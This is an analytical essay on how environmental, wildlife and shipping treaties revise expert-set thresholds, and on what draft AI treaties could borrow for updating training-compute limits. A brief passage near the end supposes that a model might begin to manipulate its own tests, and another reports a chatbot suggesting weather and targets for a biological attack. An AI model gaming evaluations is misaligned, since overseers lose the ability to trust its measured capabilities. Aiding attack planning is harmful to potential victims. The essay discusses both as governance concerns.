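Governments listed chlorpyrifos on 4 May with these exemptions. The main argument for them was food security, since some countries had no alternative known to work in local conditions. This concern is reasonable, because a country that loses a locust-control product just before a swarm can't wait for the next conference. But the committee had already reviewed possible exemptions and did not consider many of the requested ones necessary. Governments brought new requests directly to the conference, where few delegates had the expertise to check whether an alternative existed for a particular pest on a particular crop.

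The exemptions also come with limits that a refusal to list would not have imposed. Countries must register to use them, and they normally expire after five years unless the conference grants an extension. The register gives the committee dated entries to review. At the same meeting, however, South Korea obtained a four-year extension for a banned substance in firefighting foam.

### When industry misses the expert review

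In 2025 the Stockholm conference accepted all three chemicals its experts proposed, and it prides itself on never having overturned one of their recommendations. But it first reopened the definition of one group, the medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers use to soften plastics. That definition determined how many related chemicals the ban would cover, and many delegations' specialists had gone home by the time governments settled it. Some exemptions for the group, including for ammunition paints, can last until 2041. The EU asked other countries to stop bringing exemption requests that the experts had not reviewed, although one observer recalled that the EU had made some itself.

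An earlier ban on UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight, was also partly reversed. While the experts were reviewing it, the airline industry assured them that it was already switching to alternatives. After governments agreed to the ban in 2023, UV-328 turned up in sealing tape and adhesives on nearly 4,000 aircraft, with eight or nine grams in each. The total is at most about 36 kilograms, which is probably too little to be a global health threat.

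In 2025 governments added an exemption for aircraft until the end of 2030, but urged one another not to use the procedure this way again. Giulia Carlini, a lawyer who follows the treaty, discussed the risk of a bad precedent in an interview with Krishnamurthy for Down To Earth. Other companies might ignore the expert review and ask for an exemption later. The committee depends on companies for information about how chemicals are used, so their ignoring the review would damage its work even if each late exemption seemed harmless.

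Under the Stockholm Convention, a country can also reject a new listing by notifying the treaty's depositary within a year, and some countries have arranged to be bound by new listings only if they explicitly accept them. Several countries opted out of the ban on UV-328 because they were waiting for aircraft that contained it. The ability to opt out makes a vote less threatening to countries that oppose a listing. In 2015, members voted to list the wood preservative pentachlorophenol over India's objection. But they usually bargain until nobody objects, so the threat of a vote probably has more influence than the number of votes suggests.

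### Atlantic bluefin tuna

CITES (the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora) bans international commercial trade in species on Appendix I and requires permits for trade in those on Appendix II. Its members have agreed numerical guidelines for what counts as a marked decline. For commercially fished species on Appendix I, the guideline is a fall to between 5% and 20% of the historical population, with a higher figure for species that reproduce slowly.

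Whether a species qualifies for listing can depend on which historical level is used. Suppose the threshold is 15% of that level and 40,000 tonnes of a fish remain. If scientists think there were once 300,000 tonnes, the stock is at 13% and qualifies. If they start from a later estimate of 200,000 tonnes, it is at 20% and doesn't.

In 2010 Monaco proposed listing Atlantic bluefin tuna, a valuable fish that Japan buys for sushi, in Appendix I. A panel of the UN's food agency had reviewed the evidence, and a majority believed that the species met the criteria, but the panel did not reach consensus (BBC News, 2010). One panel member, Glenn Sant of the wildlife trade monitoring network TRAFFIC, told the BBC that there was "really no question" that it did.

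The CITES conference in Doha rejected Monaco's proposal on Atlantic bluefin tuna on 18 March by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions (US Department of the Interior's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Proposal Not Adopted After Intense Debate* (2010)). CITES does not count abstentions, so Monaco needed 59 of the 88 votes cast. Even with the support of every abstaining country, it would have had only 50 of 118. An EU compromise that would have delayed the ban also failed, by 72 votes to 43. Libya forced that vote while the EU, the United States and Monaco were asking for more time to negotiate, according to *CITES Fails to Protect Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, a statement by Oceana, a conservation group that supported the listing.

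According to the food agency FAO's own summary, many of the opponents did not dispute the panel's finding. They argued that CITES was the wrong body to act. Japan was willing to accept lower catches but wanted the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which sets fishing quotas, to decide them.

That argument looked convenient in 2010, because ICCAT had overseen the decline, but it looks better in hindsight. ICCAT had cut its quota for 2010 from 22,000 to 13,500 tonnes, and the stock recovered enough for ICCAT to allow 36,000 tonnes by 2020. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, moved Atlantic bluefin from Endangered to Least Concern, although the smaller western population remained depleted.

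The recovery doesn't prove that the vote was right or that the panel was wrong about the state of the stock at the time. ICCAT made its cut in November 2009, after Monaco had proposed the ban, and may have acted partly to prevent it. If so, the proposal helped the tuna even though it failed.

### Can a trade ban hurt the species it protects?

CITES' biological criteria cover whether a species is in danger and whether trade affects it, but not whether a ban would help. A government can therefore accept everything in an expert assessment and still have an evidence-based reason to vote against the listing.

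The usual argument is that people have more reason to protect animals they can profit from. Herders in the Andes can catch vicuñas, wild relatives of the llama with extremely fine wool, then shear and release them. If they can sell the wool, they have a reason to keep poachers away. If they can't, the animals only compete with their livestock for grass. From 1987, CITES moved some populations from Appendix I to Appendix II to permit sales of wool from live animals. There are now several hundred thousand vicuñas, up from a few thousand in the 1960s, but numbers had already begun to recover under the trade ban, so trade explains only part of the increase.

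A ban can also do damage before it starts. Rivalan and colleagues (2007), in *Can Bans Stimulate Wildlife Trade?*, found that legal trade in many species surged between the proposal to move them to Appendix I and the date the ban took effect, a period in which dealers had a strong incentive to stock up.

US Senator Olympia Snowe, whose state, Maine, has a bluefin fishery, used the incentive argument against the bluefin proposal. She claimed that a listing would create a "perverse incentive" by punishing countries that managed their fisheries responsibly, according to the industry site Saving Seafood. Her point has some merit where one country controls a stock, but Atlantic bluefin cross the ocean, so another country's boats can catch the fish that one country leaves in the water. Selling bluefin therefore doesn't give anyone the same reason to protect them that Andean herders have to protect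 vicuñas.

Evidence on incentives is more convincing when it concerns the species in question and a specific way of managing the trade. Almost any exporter could use more general evidence to oppose almost any listing.

### Species that nobody proposes

Governments also propose which species CITES votes on, because it has no expert committee that can put a species on the agenda by itself. Frank and Wilcove (2019), in *Long Delays in Banning Trade in Threatened Species*, compared the CITES appendices with 958 species that the Red List describes as threatened by international trade, and found that CITES did not protect 28% of them. In nearly two thirds of the cases whose timing they examined, protection came up to 19 years after the Red List identified the threat, or had still not come after up to 24 years.

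Some of this delay has causes other than political resistance. The Red List and CITES use different criteria, and a government needs good trade data before it can write a proposal. A little-known lizard may also have no ministry that cares about it. A species that is never proposed still goes without CITES protection, but a count of rejected proposals would not include it.

Traders smuggle young European eels to fish farms in Asia, although CITES has protected the species under Appendix II since 2009. The young of different eel species look nearly identical, so smugglers can label them as an unprotected kind. In November 2025, the EU, Honduras and Panama asked the CITES conference in Samarkand to add the other freshwater eels to Appendix II, which the treaty allows for look-alikes even if they aren't threatened themselves. Japan, which eats a lot of eel, campaigned against the proposal, and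 it failed with 35 votes for, 100 against and eight abstentions.

A government that voted against protecting look-alikes may have accepted that the European eel was in danger but thought that requiring permits for every eel was too much of a burden just to catch smugglers of one species. Yet an Appendix II listing would not have stopped the trade, so these governments were resisting controls much milder than those proposed for bluefin.

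### How the decision rule moves the argument

Chlorpyrifos allows the closest comparison between the rules, because governments considered it under both chemicals treaties at the same meeting in Geneva. On 4 May 2025, they agreed to eliminate it under the Stockholm Convention, with exemptions. On 8 May, they failed to list it under the Rotterdam Convention, although listing would only have required information and consent in trade. Russia opposed that listing and denied that chlorpyrifos met the criteria.

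Listing is harder under the Rotterdam Convention than under the Stockholm Convention, even though Rotterdam is the milder treaty. Under Stockholm, a reluctant government can accept the listing and negotiate exemptions for the uses it cares about. Rotterdam does not restrict use, so a government that dislikes the listing has little to bargain for and blocks it. The criteria also differ, and some delegates thought the Stockholm listing made a second one unnecessary, so the voting rule may not explain all of the difference.

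The consensus rule matters more clearly for chrysotile. In the 2025 debate, the speakers in favour represented at least 60 countries, counting the EU as 27, while six countries opposed the listing and Zimbabwe wanted to defer it. The listing would very probably have passed under a three-quarters vote. Russia and Kazakhstan might then have sought a right to opt out, but importing countries elsewhere would have received the information. Under consensus, the objectors' refusal removes that benefit for everyone. Consensus has likewise kept states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons from starting negotiations in the usual forum.

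Voting would not have saved the bluefin listing, which failed to get even a simple majority. A vote cannot protect expert advice when most governments share an interest in the trade or are persuaded that another body should handle it. It does help against a determined minority, as it did when cannabis was removed from the strictest drug schedule by 27 votes to 25.

If the bluefin proposal had passed, the dispute would probably have moved to reservations. A CITES member has 90 days to enter a reservation, which means it is treated as a non-member for trade in that species. Japan, the largest buyer of Atlantic bluefin, had indicated that it would enter one. This would have weakened the ban, but less than Japan's share of the market suggests, because countries that accepted the listing still could not have exported bluefin to Japan commercially. Japan could have used its own boats' catch and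 imported from countries that were outside the treaty or had entered reservations themselves. A reservation by one large importer therefore weakens a ban much more if an exporter enters one too.

The three rules also leave different records of what governments did with the science. Stockholm's register shows which countries use an exemption, and CITES publishes reservations by name. Rotterdam's objectors have to speak in the meeting, where reporters can record their reasons. But the bluefin vote was a secret ballot, as TRAFFIC's *Bluefin Tuna listing rejected at CITES* (2010) notes, so there is no official list of the 68 governments that voted against the listing.

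## How could an AI treaty keep its thresholds up to date?

A treaty that limited AI by training compute would need a procedure for changing the limit. Governments can expect the listing of a chemical or a species to still make sense ten years later, but AI developers need less computation each year to reach the same abilities. No AI treaty has such a procedure yet, but treaties on the ozone layer and on shipping have revised technical rules for decades without waiting for every government to ratify each change. Researchers have also drafted AI treaties that include procedures for updating the limits.

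### Why not write the number into the treaty?

A threshold in the treaty text is hard to change, which protects it from lobbying. A company that wants a looser limit has to win over many governments, and often their parliaments too. But the same difficulty keeps an outdated threshold in force. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force.

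If experts can change a treaty's threshold, it can keep pace with the technology, but governments have to accept rules they have not yet seen. Suppose a country joins a treaty that bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and its companies build a data centre for training runs just below that limit. Two years later, a committee lowers the limit to 10²⁴ without a vote from the government, and the data centre loses much of its value. A government that foresees this may stay out of the treaty or demand a veto over changes, which would make the threshold hard to update again.

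The EU lets the Commission amend its training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations unless Parliament or the Council objects. The EU can do this because its members already accept common laws and courts, which the United States and China do not.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of gases that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It counts each gas by its weight multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of damage relative to CFC-11. For example, 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and 50 tonnes of CFC-115 (potential 0.6) count as 130 tonnes.

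Governments can change both the limits and the potentials through what the protocol calls adjustments:

1. Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the costs. Governments use their reports to reassess the controls at least every four years.
2. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. Governments try to reach consensus. As a last resort they can vote, and the adjustment needs two thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
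4. The decision normally takes effect six months after governments receive formal notice of it. It binds every party, including those that voted against it.

Suppose 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote on an adjustment. It needs 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from developed countries. If 90 developing and 10 developed countries support it, it has the required two thirds but fails because too few developed countries voted for it. This rule keeps either group from imposing costs on the other.

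A government that loses the vote can't opt out of the adjustment and can only leave the whole protocol, with a year's notice. Governments have adopted adjustments by consensus, so the option of a vote has served mainly as a threat.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure has produced large changes. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 turned this into a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996.

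Governments accepted this much delegation partly because it has a clear boundary. An adjustment can tighten the controls on a gas that is already on the list, but adding a new gas takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate, were added that way in 2016. A government that joined in 1987 knew which gases its limits would cover, though not how strict they would become. It also helped that industry was developing substitutes, that a fund paid developing countries for the cost of switching, and that parties restricted trade with countries outside the protocol.

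### How shipping treaties treat silence as consent

When governments rewrote SOLAS in 1974, they reversed what happens if a government does nothing. The new procedure, known as tacit acceptance, covers most of the treaty's technical rules:

1. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before its safety committee considers it.
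2. The committee adopts it by two thirds of the parties present and voting, with at least a third of all parties in the room.
3. Governments then have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if the committee so decides. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected. A government can also give notice that it needs up to a year longer.

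Under tacit acceptance, 51 of 150 parties have to object to stop an amendment. Under the old rule, 100 had to accept it, so a government that never completed the paperwork counted against it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance to introduce a security code for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which was in force by July 2004.

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has a similar procedure with an objection period of at least ten months.

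Tacit acceptance helps only after a majority has adopted a change. In October 2025, after strong American opposition, governments at the IMO voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year a decision on charging ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. Because the charge had not been adopted, governments' silence could not count as acceptance.

### The numbers in draft AI treaties

Researchers who draft AI treaties mostly use compute thresholds, but they disagree on the level. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Most of these thresholds are well below those in national laws. Some drafts add higher tiers. Tolga Bilge's would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

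The drafters agree that the threshold must change over time but disagree on how often. Under one proposal, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, while Heim and Koessler suggested revisions as often as every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues would leave the threshold to the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. These institutes would also test models above it and could require a pause.

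The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

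| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| up to 10²² FLOP | no approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |
| more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | banned |

The ban would be strict, since between 50 and 100 models, including DeepSeek-V3, had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they write that their figures "should still be treated only as guesses". They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

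A technical body would propose changes to the thresholds, and an Executive Council would oversee that body. The council would start with the United States and China as its only members, each with a veto, and other countries would have no vote. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

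This is fast, but the default favours the old limit. Suppose the technical body finds a training method that makes runs of 5 × 10²³ FLOP dangerous, and lowers the ban's threshold to that level. If China or the United States refuses to confirm the change, the old limit returns a month later, even though both countries have seen the evidence.

Scher and colleagues also propose banning research that makes training more efficient, to keep the threshold from becoming outdated. Without the ban, at the threefold yearly gain they assume, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after about 4.2 years. Anyone could then produce it without approval, using 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a week. The ban would slow these gains if it worked, but it would require much more of governments than a compute limit does, and inspectors would find a new idea far harder to detect than a large data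 centre.

### When should the limits end?

The Montreal Protocol's limits have mostly become tighter, but an AI treaty might also need to relax its limits as safety research improves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment. None of these treaties specifies conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a country that wants to leave before then.

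One option is to ask a council of experts whether AI has become safe enough. Finke points out that governments may weigh dangers such as mass unemployment and rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious. They would then see its verdict as a limit on their sovereignty. Limiting capabilities instead of compute would reduce the need for such a verdict, but nobody has defined capability levels that a determined developer couldn't game.

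Finke recommends a compute limit that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. Governments would have to agree to the conditions. If they couldn't, they might extend the limit by two years or let the agreement end. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. The short notice would let members respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

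Under this arrangement, governments accept fewer unknown rules than under the Scher draft, because they approve the conditions for relaxing the limit in advance. But extending the limit also requires agreement, so a government that wants it to end can refuse every proposal and wait for it to expire. Companies that expect it to expire could spend its last year preparing larger training runs, a risk Finke acknowledges for any fixed term. Letting the limit continue unless most members voted to end it would remove the reward for waiting, though some governments might then refuse to join.

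### A model changes more than a molecule does

The ozone treaty's experts could revise their estimate of how much damage CFC-11 does, but the gas stayed the same. An AI model can become more capable when users give it tools, let it reason for longer or train it further. Scher and colleagues expect that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better, so the technical body they propose would keep testing old models as well as new ones. A classification therefore describes what testers could get a model to do on a certain date, with certain tools.

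Adjusting the ozone treaty's limits can reduce next year's supply of a gas already in wide use, because factories have to make every tonne of CFC. A lower limit on AI training has no effect on a model that already exists, and no government can recall published weights once people have copied them. The ozone treaty has a similar problem with the gas in old refrigerators, but that gas can't be copied. An AI threshold therefore has to be low enough before a dangerous model appears, when the evidence for lowering it is weakest.

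Rival governments can also check each other's chemistry more easily than each other's AI models, because two laboratories can analyse samples of the same gas and compare results. A thorough test of an AI model may require access to its weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Scholefield and colleagues report that national institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so governments would need to accept each other's results. But changes in a test's wording can alter a model's score considerably. An American official who learned that a Chinese model had scored poorly on a biological weapons test couldn't easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers hadn't tried hard.

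Compute is easier for rivals to agree on, because inspectors can count chips and check how they are used without judging how dangerous a model is. This is the best argument for using compute in a treaty, despite its flaws as a measure of danger.

### Would the major powers negotiate at all?

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, doubts that any of this is realistic. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he argues that an agreement needs a shared perception of the threat, a shared view that governments must act on it, and few participants. He thinks the second condition is missing. China has expressed concern about AI weapons but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear.

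He also warns that China might negotiate to slow down the United States. In talks on conventional arms, he writes, China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. Compute thresholds suit this tactic well. If the largest American training run used 10²⁷ FLOP and the largest Chinese one 10²⁶, a limit anywhere between the two would restrain only American companies. If the threshold were adjustable, negotiators would argue over where to set it at every revision.

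Lewis is less convincing on biological weapons. He argues that they are easy to make but hard to use, that hardly anyone has used them, and that AI doesn't change this. But Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. AI might also help people use such weapons. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) describes a 2023 briefing to American officials by the former weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande, who said a chatbot had suggested suitable weather and targets for an attack as well as a recipe. This is only an anecdote, and nobody tested whether the advice would have worked.

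His alternative is to supplement existing agreements such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. As NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) points out, that treaty has aged well because it defines a biological weapon by its purpose. But malicious intent is hard to prove, and the treaty has no verification system. In September 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues in response that such a tool could help members interpret information, but couldn't create a verification regime they have never agreed to. The existing treaty therefore avoids outdated thresholds but leaves the harder problem of checking compliance unsolved.

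The best reply to Lewis is that rivals can make a narrower agreement than he assumes. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that they negotiate when to slow down instead of how fast AI should advance. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow specified work when the signs appear. Neither side would need to trust the other if detection were likely enough, and the consequences serious enough, to deter cheating. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, so she has some experience of governments that cooperate without much trust.

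Some evidence suggests that the United States and China see the same dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that experts in the two countries already share a "very general understanding" of harmful uses and reasonable countermeasures. Less than a month after Lewis described a lack of interest in formal agreements, the two governments announced their dialogue on AI, though they are still far from agreeing on limits.

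Wagman's plan still depends on measurement. Inspectors might notice a jump in chip use, but only the developer may know that a model has begun to manipulate its tests. Diplomacy is also slow. According to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, the 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. If one uncontroversial sentence takes that long, governments can't renegotiate a threshold every time the technology changes. They would have to agree beforehand on a procedure for changing it.

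### What an AI treaty could borrow

The older procedures are too slow to copy unchanged. The table shows the shortest normal time from circulating a proposal to a binding rule, and how much the compute needed for a given ability would fall in that time, assuming it falls by two thirds a year.

| Procedure | Time | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 12 months | 3-fold |
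| MARPOL amendment | 22 months | 7.5-fold |
| SOLAS amendment | 24 months | 9-fold |

Shorter deadlines would help, and so would the Montreal Protocol's practice of specifying in advance what can change without ratification. An AI treaty could, for instance, let experts move the ban line anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP and require ratification for anything outside that range. Before joining, a government would know the strictest limit the experts could set. The range would eventually become outdated too, but more slowly than a single number.

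An AI treaty could also have an equivalent of the protocol's adjustable potentials. Experts could multiply the operations in a training run by a factor for the efficiency of current methods. With a factor of three, a run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and exceed a limit of 10²⁴. The limit itself would stay the same, which might be easier to defend politically than lowering it. But estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary so much that companies would probably dispute the factor instead of the limit.

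The voting rules would be harder to apply to AI. The Montreal Protocol has about 200 parties, and no two countries controlled the supply of CFCs the way the United States and China dominate advanced AI. SOLAS gives extra weight to countries with large fleets, and an AI treaty could do the same for computing power. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Under SOLAS, countries with half the world's shipping tonnage can block a change. If the same rule applied to computing power, the United States could block any change alone but China could not, so China would be unlikely to agree.

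Both countries would therefore probably insist on a veto, but tacit acceptance could still change how it works. In the Scher draft, an emergency limit lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. The treaty could instead keep the new limit in force unless one of them formally objected within those 30 days and gave its reasons, so that neither government could block the change simply by failing to reply.
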